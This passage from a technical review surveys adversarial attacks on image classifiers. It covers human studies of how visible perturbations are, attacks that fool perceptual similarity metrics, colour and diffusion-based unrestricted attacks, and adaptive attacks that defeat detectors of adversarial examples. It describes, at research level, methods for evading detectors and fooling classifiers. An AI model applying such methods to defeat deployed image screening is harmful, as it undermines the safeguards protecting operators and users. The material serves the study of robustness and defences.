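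SSIM and distances between network features failed the test too. The feature distance was 1.8 for just noticeable red dots on the macaw and 13.6 for a just noticeable PGD perturbation. This is not a fair test of feature distances in general, because the features came from Inception v3, the network the attack had targeted, and an attack on a network is bound to disturb its features. The study did not test LPIPS.

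The statistical tests reject an exact match between a measure and human perception, but no simple formula was likely to match exactly. Among the measures tried, the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed sizes of the changes, varied least at the point where observers noticed a difference. This ranking depends on how the researchers put the measures on a common scale and is based on three photographs, so it is weak evidence for replacing L2 or L∞ with the 3-norm.

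### Rating 360 attacked pictures

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) covered more attacks and more metrics. The researchers applied six attacks at five strengths each to twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 images. Eighteen people viewed each image beside its original in a laboratory with controlled lighting and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with fifteen metrics and three norms.

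| Measure | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Linear correlation after fitting a curve |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

MAD, the best-performing metric, uses one method for barely visible distortions and another for obvious ones. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that fidelity metrics should replace them. Their results support this for L∞, which doesn't measure how many values change, but not for L2. L2 ties with PSNR in rank correlation, because both put images of equal size in the same order of distortion, and only MAD of the fifteen metrics does better.

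This seems to conflict with the arrow-key study, in which the L2 norm at the point of noticing varied fourfold on one photograph. The likely reason is that Fezza and colleagues chose perturbation strengths from invisible to severe, including one setting with a budget larger than the whole range of pixel values. Most measures can distinguish a badly damaged picture from a nearly clean one. A fourfold error matters little over such a wide range, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a particular perturbation is just above or just below the threshold.

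### Same or different?

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to use LPIPS as an attack budget, so they first compared it with human judgments. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each, and the researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two pictures were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

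| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack (same LPIPS limits) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The percentages are the shares of pairs that people called different. LPIPS based on AlexNet correlated more strongly with these shares (0.94) than SSIM or L2 did. The correlation is between averages, one for each attack at each strength. It shows that LPIPS can distinguish a more visible kind of attack from a less visible one, but not how well it predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

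The last two rows are also evidence against treating an LPIPS limit as a limit on visibility. Both attacks had the same LPIPS limits, yet at 0.5 people noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often. Part of the gap may arise because an attack doesn't have to reach its limit. The paper describes the Lagrangian attack as imperceptible at a strength that cuts the most robust classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. At that strength, people called 27% of the pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

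LPIPS still proved useful for defence. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, limiting the perturbations by LPIPS distance instead of a norm, then tested it with five other attacks on images from 100 ImageNet classes. It classified 32.5% of the images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained against just one of them.

### Telling people what to look for

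A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gave its 330 participants a better chance of spotting perturbations by first showing them examples of clean and perturbed pictures, including a heavily perturbed one at 8/255 and a faint one at 1/255. Each participant then viewed 50 photographs of birds, one at a time, and decided whether each had been altered. The set consisted of ten photographs in five versions: the original and perturbations at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

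People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful, and that robustness to small perturbations deserves more attention.

At the same nominal budget of 8/255, then, one study found that people noticed 39% of perturbations and the other found over 80%. The tasks were very different:

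| | Laidlaw and colleagues | Redgrave and Czajka |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Two pictures, one second each | One picture at a time |
| Original available | Yes, in the pair | Only as one of the 50 pictures |
| Examples of perturbations beforehand | Not part of the reported procedure | Yes |
| Pictures | 100 ImageNet classes | Birds |
| Noticed at 4/255 | 11% | More than half |
| Noticed at 8/255 | 39% | Over 80% |

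Knowing what adversarial noise looks like probably helped more than seeing the original for one second. The bird photographs may also have made the noise easier to see, because such pictures often have a smooth, out-of-focus background. The attacked networks also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, and perturbations against such networks tend to follow the shapes in a picture more closely than perturbations against ordinary ones.

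The higher figure is the better guide for a security claim, because an inspector looking for tampering will know what it looks like. For a picture someone scrolls past on a phone, even 39% may be too high. A claim that 8/255 is imperceptible can be tested only if the paper describes the observer and the task.

### Fooling the metrics

A metric built on a neural network might share the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets containing a reference picture and two distorted versions of it. They kept 12,227 sets in which all the human judges had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version until the metric rated the other one as closer.

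Their PGD attack could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is just under 4 steps out of 255. They also ran the one-pixel attack. The shares of flipped sets below include only sets where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Verdicts flipped by PGD | Verdicts flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
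| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matches human judgments of ordinary distortions far more often than L2 does, but it is far more vulnerable to adversarial ones. DISTS, which also uses a neural network, was slightly more robust to PGD than L2, so learned metrics are not always this vulnerable. DISTS did badly against the one-pixel attack, though the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel made up a larger share of the image than it would in a normal photograph.

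Perturbations also transferred between metrics. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet by combining PGD with an attack that shifts pixels slightly sideways. With 20 PGD steps, the resulting images reversed 43% of the results from LPIPS with VGG, 33% from DISTS, 26% from SSIM and 12% from L2.

The researchers based their claim that people would not notice these perturbations on their own inspection and on the root-mean-square error, which is itself a similarity metric, the kind of measure whose reliability the study questions. The errors were small, averaging 1.3 steps for successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet, so the claim is plausible for most of the pictures.

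All these attacks produce changes that people can't see but that a metric scores as large. Citing a low LPIPS score as evidence of stealth carries the opposite risk, that a visible change has been scored as small. The risk is greatest when the attack itself uses LPIPS as its limit, since the optimiser then searches for changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. The higher visibility of the Lagrangian attack fits this pattern. Scoring the result with a different metric would help somewhat, although the transfer results suggest that metrics share some of their weaknesses.

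### How papers report visibility now

Some recent papers make narrower claims. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a collection of 216,000 perturbed pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images. They measured the perturbations with two metrics:

| Budget | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

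Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the changes to any of these pictures imperceptible. They argue that a low LPIPS is evidence of less measured distortion but does not show that people would miss it. The same perturbation budget also distorts some pictures much more than others. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, nearly as large as the average.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also distinguishes measured distortion from what people can see. Attacks with an L1 budget tend to concentrate their changes in a few pixels, so the paper added a cap on how far any one value may move. With a cap of 4/255, one such attack on ImageNet pictures had a median LPIPS about 68% lower and a median DISTS about 62% lower. The paper explicitly does not present these reductions as proof that people can't see the change.

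Privacy research also provides evidence that a budget is a poor guide to visibility. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compared ways to stop AI models working out where a photograph was taken. Two of the older methods, MM-PGD and GeoShield, add adversarial noise with the same L∞ limit of 8/255. On 100 street scenes, GeoShield's pictures had an LPIPS 7.7 times as high as MM-PGD's. Jin and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because GeoShield changed 99.3% of the pixels and MM-PGD changed 61.3%. That is only 1.6 times as many, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. GeoShield also runs for 100 steps instead of 20 and attacks different networks, which could affect both the pattern of the noise and how much of the budget each pixel uses.

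In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) reported nine scores because they considered no single one adequate. Six compare each altered picture with its original: PSNR, multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ and LF. Two more, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the altered picture on its own, which matters when the viewer will never see the original. The ninth, FID, was calculated on 1,000 test pictures, which is rather few for estimating the covariances of about 2,000 features.

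Dai and colleagues also question the habit of comparing attacks at one budget. At 16/255, attacks that transfer well to other networks tend to look worse than plain PGD, but a stronger attack can reach the same success rate with a smaller budget. When the team varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all the visibility measures.

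They then added a penalty to discourage the attack from pushing values to the limit, because doing so produces coloured speckles. At a budget of 16/255, the penalty improved LPIPS by 17% on average and NIQE by 14%, with no loss of attack success. Improvement on several different metrics is better evidence than improvement on one. But all nine scores come from formulas or networks, not human observers, and most people could easily still see a perturbation at 16/255 after a 17% reduction in LPIPS.

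## Six attacks that change colour or content, judged by 346 people

A limit on how much pixel values can change rules out some changes that nobody would notice. If an attacker shifts a photograph one pixel to the right, values along a sharp black-and-white edge change by up to 255 steps, but the picture looks the same. An attacker can also turn a red umbrella blue, and it will still look like an ordinary umbrella. Dropping the limit also helps attackers get past adversarial training, which usually prepares a network only for perturbations within a norm bound.

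Attacks without a perturbation budget produce what researchers call unrestricted adversarial examples. Nothing guarantees that the changes are small, so researchers have to test on people how visible they are. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) did this for six attacks, three that change colours and three that use an image generator.

### Moving pixels and hiding changes in fine detail

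The one-pixel shift comes from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Their attack, stAdv, warps the picture. Each pixel of the new picture, at position (u, v), takes its value from a nearby position in the original:

x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest values. Three tenths of the way from a pixel of 100 to a neighbour of 200, it reads 130. The attack then searches for the displacements that minimise:

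f(x′) + τ · Σ √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner penalty on the gap between class scores, τ is a weight, and the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q. Shifting the whole picture adds nothing to the sum, because all the neighbours move together. The sum becomes large if one pixel moves very differently from its neighbours, so the attack produces a smooth warp, usually strongest near the edges of the object.

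A small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 49% of the warped pictures and 21% of the pictures altered by a Carlini–Wagner attack limited to 8/255. The training evidently didn't carry over well to warping. But stAdv, the warping attack, had no equivalent limit, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger when both are equally visible.

Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet pictures, one original and one warped, for two seconds a pair, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped picture in 47% of 2,740 answers. If everyone who noticed the warp chose the original and everyone else guessed, people noticed it about 6% of the time. The result is roughly three standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so the warp was very hard to see but probably not invisible.

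Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, put the changes into fine detail instead. Their attack, SSAH, uses a wavelet transform to split a picture into a coarse version (the low frequencies) and the remaining detail (the high frequencies). They chose the Haar wavelet, so the coarse version replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. The attack penalises only changes to the coarse version. Changing a block's four pixels from 100 to 108, 92, 92 and 108 incurs no penalty because the average stays at 100, while raising all four to 108 incurs the full penalty.

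SSAH fools the network by pushing the picture's internal features away from those of the original and towards those of the least similar picture in the same batch. It fooled an ImageNet network on 98% of pictures, with an FID of 3.90 against 12.14 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations, however, had a smaller L2 norm (1.51 against 1.81), even though Luo and colleagues set κ to 40 instead of zero, which enlarges them.

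Their evidence that people won't see the changes is metrics and example pictures, with no human study. The penalty allows fine noise in a clear sky, where people notice it most easily, although the noise in the examples gathered around edges and textures.

### Changing colours

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack by Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues that keeps the Carlini–Wagner search but measures distance by perceived colour difference. It uses the CIEDE2000 formula, so it can change strong colours more than greys. On the rough scale in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people have to look closely to see a colour difference of 1 to 2, and notice one of 2 to 10 at a glance.

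In the ImageNet comparison by Luo and colleagues, the largest change to each image averaged 0.12, or about 31 steps out of 255, for a version of this attack called PerC-AL, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The two attacks had nearly the same FID, which is weak evidence that the larger changes looked no worse.

The three colour attacks in SCOOTER recolour whole regions. The simplest, SemanticAdv (SemAdv), tries up to 1,000 random shifts in the hue and saturation of the entire picture, leaving the brightness component unchanged.

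*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv, an attack that uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen points, and the attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier makes a mistake. It starts with true colours in regions where the colouring network's predictions are most certain, such as a grey road, and leaves more freedom to change regions that could plausibly be many colours. In the paper's tests, the largest change averaged about 114 steps out of 255.

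An early version of cAdv, which altered the colouring network itself, turned a grey road blue. The classifier then labelled the car on the road a tench, a kind of fish, perhaps because it had learned to associate blue with fish. Natural Color Fool (NCF), the remaining colour attack, recolours each region using colour distributions taken from a large collection of real scenes.

### Editing a picture inside a diffusion model

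A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Many of these models work on a latent representation, a shorter list of numbers that a decoder converts into pixels. Small changes to those numbers tend to alter content, such as the texture of a wall, instead of adding speckles. Even when an attack limits changes to the latent representation, the pixels can change by any amount.

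DiffAttack adjusts the latent numbers to fool the classifier. It also constrains the diffusion model's attention maps to help preserve the picture's layout. These maps record how strongly the model relates parts of the picture to one another.

AdvPP treats the attack as a sampling problem:

p(x′) ∝ p_victim(x′) · p_distance(x′)

The victim term is high when the classifier gives the picture the attacker's label. The distance term comes from a generative model and is high when the picture's content resembles the original's. A picture is likely to come up only if both terms are reasonably high.

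ACA converts the photograph into latent numbers, changes them in ten gradient steps, and generates a new picture from the result. Computing the exact gradient would require going back through all 50 steps of the noise-removal process, so ACA uses an approximation. Even so, each picture takes about two and a half minutes.

### How SCOOTER tests imperceptibility

Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility by comparing average ratings:

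| average R(x′) − average R(x) | ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating of how genuine a picture looks, x′ stands for altered pictures, x for originals, and Δ is the largest gap allowed between their ratings. Altered pictures only have to look about as genuine as the photographs they came from, which matters because many ImageNet photographs are old and badly lit. Most people must also still give an unrestricted adversarial example its original label, while the classifier gives it a different one.

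The researchers used the online service Prolific to recruit people who said they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test with five images, then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. In the SemAdv experiment, these and later checks left 74 of the 128 people invited. Seventeen failed the colour test, although some were probably just inattentive, since many people never chose the option for "no digit".

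Each remaining participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, one at a time and with no time limit. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants seldom saw both versions of the same photograph, because the software drew the pictures at random. The study also included six attention checks: three heavily damaged pictures and three with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. It excluded anyone who failed two or more. Across all six attacks, 346 people gave 17,300 ratings of real photographs and 17,300 of altered ones.

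### Proving that two ratings are practically the same

An ordinary significance test can't show that an attack is imperceptible. It measures the evidence against the assumption that real and altered pictures get the same ratings. If that evidence is weak, the ratings may be the same, or the researchers may have tested too few people to detect a difference.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is larger than a chosen margin, rather than that there is no gap. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 rating points and ran two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the gap is above +0.2 and the other with the null hypothesis that it is below −0.2. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if they could reject both.

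The margin comes from the ratings of real photographs. For each of the three colour attacks, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of these photographs. The group averages differed from the full-sample average by up to 0.19, so a gap of less than 0.2 could be due to chance.

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. That alone doesn't prove that people could see the alterations, because a study with five participants would probably fail too. But the researchers also reported p-values for the assumption that real photographs scored more than 0.2 points higher than the altered images, and every one rounded to 1.000. In a one-sided test, the p-value for the opposite assumption, a gap of 0.2 or less, is one minus that number, so it is below 0.001 for every attack. The data therefore rule out a gap small enough to count as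 equivalent.

### The ratings

| Attack | Method | Network fooled | Real photographs | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 |
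| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 |

Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. Its pictures typically scored between "unsure" and "probably modified". NCF fooled the network far more often than any other attack, but it often covered the whole picture in strong, unnatural colour.

People shown AdvPP or ACA pictures trusted real photographs less, and took about 23 minutes to finish instead of 18 or 19. The subtler alterations evidently made them suspicious of every picture. SemAdv ranks ahead of ACA if we compare only the ratings of altered pictures, but ACA is slightly ahead if we compare the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures.

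More sophisticated attacks weren't reliably harder to notice. SemAdv, a random colour shift from 2018, had a smaller gap than three of the newer attacks. DiffAttack left textures unrealistically smooth and damaged written text, and ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

AdvPP's lead is partly due to selection. Participants rated only pictures that had fooled the network, and AdvPP fooled it with only 241 of 2,966 photographs. Those may have been the ones that needed only a slight change. NCF's figures cover over 2,700 pictures, including many on which no subtle attack could have succeeded. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, fits this explanation. It looks for the smallest change that fools a group of surrogate networks. Its gap was only 1.01, narrower than AdvPP's, but only 108 of its pictures fooled the target.

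### Metrics that preferred the most obvious attack

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks with eight automated metrics. For each metric, the best attack got five points and the worst got none, so the highest possible total was 40. The Fréchet distance in the table works like FID but uses a newer network, DINOv2. The table ranks the attacks by people's ratings, with the smallest gap at the top.

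| Attack | Successful pictures | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Metric points | TOPIQ's correlation with people | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 17 | 0.10 | 29% |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 11 | 0.14 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 422 | 1,329 | 21 | 0.46 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 21 | 0.27 | 89% |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 19 | −0.06 | 90% |
| NCF | 2,736 | 147 | 31 | 0.13 | 95% |

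NCF scored best on the metrics by a wide margin and the two least noticeable attacks scored worst, almost the reverse of the human order. Differences in the number of pictures per attack probably explain part of this. The Fréchet distance compares two whole sets, and 241 pictures can't match the variety of 2,966 photographs from nearly a thousand classes, however natural each one looks. The two attacks with the fewest pictures have the largest distances, and the one with the most pictures has the smallest. Some of the other metrics also give better scores to sets that cover the variety of the originals. A fairer comparison would have used the same number of pictures for every attack.

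Metrics that compare each picture with its own original avoid this problem, but they also predicted people's ratings poorly. The researchers tested 15 of them, including SSIM and LPIPS. The best overall was TOPIQ, a neural network that weights distortions according to what the picture shows. Its rank correlation with people's ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack, SemAdv.

These correlations are far below the 0.94 to 0.97 that Fezza and colleagues found for SSIM, PSNR and MAD, which were also tested here. Fezza and colleagues used perturbations from faint to severe, while each correlation here covers a single attack at one setting. They also had 18 ratings for every picture. In SCOOTER, the NCF pictures that were rated had fewer than two ratings each on average, so their scores depended heavily on who rated them, and even a perfect metric would have correlated poorly. Sparse ratings can't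 explain the result for AdvPP, though, because its pictures had about ten ratings each and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10.

### AI models as judges

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues looked for a cheaper way by giving the same pictures to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with instructions based on those given to people. Using GPT-4o to rate all 2,966 pictures from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90.

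GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real and 89% to 95% of the pictures from four attacks as modified. It did worst on the two attacks that people also found hardest, flagging 61% of ACA's pictures and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's pictures was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52. A researcher could use GPT-4o to reject an obviously visible attack cheaply, but a "real" rating from it is poor evidence that people would be fooled.

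Tests of newer models on related tasks have had mixed results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with people on 198 pictures, a mix of real portraits and imitations by two image generators. In June 2026, the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. After the study added five models in July, frontier models passed those adults in accuracy, but not in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

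In *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark of manipulated academic images, GPT-5.1 was right only 60% of the time about whether content had been inserted, removed or altered. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 27%. A current model might well beat GPT-4o on AdvPP's pictures, but neither benchmark contains adversarial examples, and a model that is good at detecting one kind of forgery evidently isn't always good at detecting others.

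### A hardened target and forewarned participants

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training at 4/255. They chose it so that small pixel changes would not be enough to fool it, which makes the test demanding but may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes. NCF and cAdv looked worse in their study than in the original papers. They suggest that the cause may be the hardened network or cherry-picked examples in the original papers.

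To check whether the results depended on the hardened network, they ran the altered pictures through four ordinary classifiers. The changes were not consistently easier or harder to see in pictures that fooled more classifiers, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. This doesn't answer the objection, because every picture in the analysis had been made to fool the hardened network. A direct test would show people pictures made to fool an ordinary network.

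Participants also knew what to look for. The study's title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions showed examples of odd colours, noise and unnaturally sharp edges. A leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Real photographs averaged 0.87 across the six experiments, below "probably real", so people were suspicious even of unmodified images. The ratings therefore measure how well an attack avoids detection when people are looking for changes, rather than when they glance at an image casually.

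### The same attack, judged almost natural

Bhattad and colleagues got a very different result for cAdv. They recruited 598 people, showed them each pair of pictures for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. With cAdv's best setting, participants chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the setting closest to SCOOTER's, they chose it 47.3% of the time, yet SCOOTER's participants gave cAdv an average score of −1.67, nearer "definitely modified" than "probably modified". The same team also tested tAdv, which blends in texture from another picture, and participants chose its pictures 43.3% of the time.

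The pair test could detect obvious noise. When the researchers let a repeated fast gradient sign attack change values by up to 0.347 on a 0 to 1 scale, people chose its pictures only 33.2% of the time. The cAdv pictures had even larger maximum changes, which supports the idea that a large but smooth colour change can look natural.

But the question was whether a picture looked realistic, and an edited picture can look realistic. A viewer might find a blue car as believable as a grey one and choose either. SCOOTER instructed people to count filters and unusual colouring as modifications, so a viewer who suspected that a car had been recoloured had a reason to give the picture a lower rating.

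The way the pictures were paired also made alterations harder to spot. Bhattad and colleagues formed 600 pairs from 200 altered pictures and their 200 originals, so many pairs must have shown two different photographs. People chose the altered cAdv picture 65% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% when it showed a photocopier. They were apparently judging the subject as well as the editing, and choices based on the subject push the average towards 50%.

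Bhattad and colleagues also attacked a different target, an ordinary ResNet-50. The two studies thus differ in the question, the viewing time, the preparation of the participants and the network's resistance to attack. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask people both questions about the same set of pictures, altered once to fool an ordinary network and once to fool a hardened one.

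## Ten detectors of adversarial examples and how they failed

People who know what to look for notice many perturbations, but nobody can inspect every picture sent to a busy classifier. Software could screen the pictures and refuse suspicious ones. This seems easier than classifying altered pictures correctly, because a detector doesn't have to work out what they originally showed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them.

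Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker tries to fool the classifier and does not know there is a detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, including its weights, and tries to fool both. A third attacker knows the type of detector but not its weights, and has to train a copy. All three used the L2 search that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2016, aimed at a chosen wrong label. Without a detector, the search needed an average L2 distortion of 2.05 on MNIST.

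### The detector's score as another term to minimise

The 2016 search minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty, f, that falls to zero once the chosen label takes the lead. An adaptive attack adds another penalty, g, that falls to zero once the detector's score drops below its alarm threshold:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ( f(x + δ) + g(x + δ) )

Most detectors, like the classifier, are differentiable, so an attacker can use gradient descent to search for a perturbation that fools both. A detector therefore adds security only if fooling both takes a much larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone.

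The two-pixel classifier used earlier to explain the Carlini–Wagner attack shows how little protection a detector may add. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the shortest step to the boundary lowers them to 0.38 and 0.34, an L2 distance of 0.200. Suppose that natural pictures always have two equal pixels and that a detector rejects any picture whose pixels differ. The detector catches this attack every time. But an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account, can reach the boundary by lowering both pixels by 0.143, which keeps them equal. That step has a length of 0.202, so evading the detector requires a step only 1% longer.

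### What the ten detectors measured

The last column of the table gives the average L2 distortion that an adaptive attack needed.

| Detector | Unaware attack, MNIST | Unaware attack, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught with 40% false alarms | MNIST 2.26; CIFAR-10 up by under 5% |
| Separate network that sees the picture | 98% caught | 70% caught with 40% false alarms | MNIST 2.31; CIFAR-10 up by under 5% |
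| Separate network that sees hidden layers | Not designed for MNIST | 81% caught with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 up by 34% |
| Principal components of the picture | Caught | No detectable difference | Evaded by leaving the late components alone |
| Classifying from the first components only | Not a detector | Not tested | MNIST: less than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% caught with 37% false alarms | 56% caught with 40% false alarms | Not needed |
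| Maximum mean discrepancy | Missed in a set of 100 | Missed in a set of 10,000 | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Caught | Ineffective | MNIST 3.81 |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | MNIST 3.68; CIFAR-10 1.1 |
| Blurring | 80% of attacks undone | No figure | No increase |

The detectors in the top three rows are neural networks trained on a mixture of normal and attacked pictures. The one that reads hidden layers had caught 99% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, but it caught only 81% when tested against a stronger attack, which shows how much a weak test can overstate a detector's performance. Carlini and Wagner found this group the least effective of all. That is not very surprising, since the detectors are neural networks too and adversarial examples can also fool them.

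Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies, ordered from most variation to least. Attacked MNIST digits differed from normal ones mainly in the last directions. This difference came from the blank border around every MNIST digit, which CIFAR-10 photographs lack, so it is not a general mark of adversarial examples. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always zero in normal digits, and ordinary attacks leave a little grey there.

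A related defence kept only the first 25 directions before classifying. Fooling a simple network then took nearly three times as much distortion, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool and more accurate. Another detector applied the same analysis to hidden layers and sent each picture through a chain of small classifiers, any of which could reject it. The whole chain rejected 92% of normal MNIST digits and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs.

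The statistical tests check whether pictures come from the same distribution as normal ones. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares two whole sets of pictures, then shuffles pictures between the sets many times and recalculates to judge whether the difference is due to chance. It missed the attack on CIFAR-10 even when every picture in a set of 10,000 was adversarial. Kernel density estimation checks whether the network's last hidden layer responds to a picture much as it does to training pictures with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the photographs they came from. On MNIST, however, evading the detector required larger changes, which people could begin to notice.

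Dropout, a standard training technique, switches off random parts of a network. Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training, ran each picture through the network many times and measured how much the output varied. The variation is zero if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs are certain of "cat" and half of "dog". They flagged a picture as adversarial if the variation exceeded about 0.02.

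This detector still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. The attack struggled because the variation depends on the network's probabilities, which give gradient descent poor slopes, as they had with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner then attacked many fixed versions of the network at once, so that the wrong label would hold whichever parts dropout turned off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times the usual distortion. They call dropout the only defence of the ten that they didn't completely break.

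They also describe the changes to the CIFAR-10 pictures as entirely imperceptible, based on examples printed in the paper. An L2 distortion of 1.1 is about five steps out of 255 per value. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people who had been warned in advance spotted most perturbations of four steps, although the photographs were larger. The claim therefore needs a test with observers.

Blurring replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block. This undoes many barely successful attacks, but it is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, and an adaptive attack includes that layer.

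### Why a poor adaptive attack flatters a detector

The failed attempt on dropout points to a general problem with attacks that add the two penalties together. The attacker has to choose how to weight the penalties, and a bad choice wastes the perturbation. For example, the image may end up far below the detector's alarm threshold while the classifier still labels it correctly.

A recent defence for CLIP, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), shows the effect. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% when the attack ignored the detector, 27.2% when the attack gave the detector's term a weight of 0.1, and 34.7% when the weight was 1. Testing only a weight of 1 would have overstated the robustness by at least 7.5 percentage points, and some untried weight may lower the accuracy further.

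*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) removed the weight that balances fooling the classifier against evading the detector. At each step, its attack works only on whichever of these two conditions the picture doesn't yet meet. One version also removes the part of the step that would undo progress on the other condition. The paper tested the attack on four previously unbroken detectors, including one that deliberately plants weaknesses in the network so that attacks follow recognisable patterns. The original papers had reported attack success rates of at most 2% to 13%. With the detectors set to 5% false alarms, the new attack succeeded 83% to 100% of the time with a budget of 0.01, and always with a budget of about 8/255.

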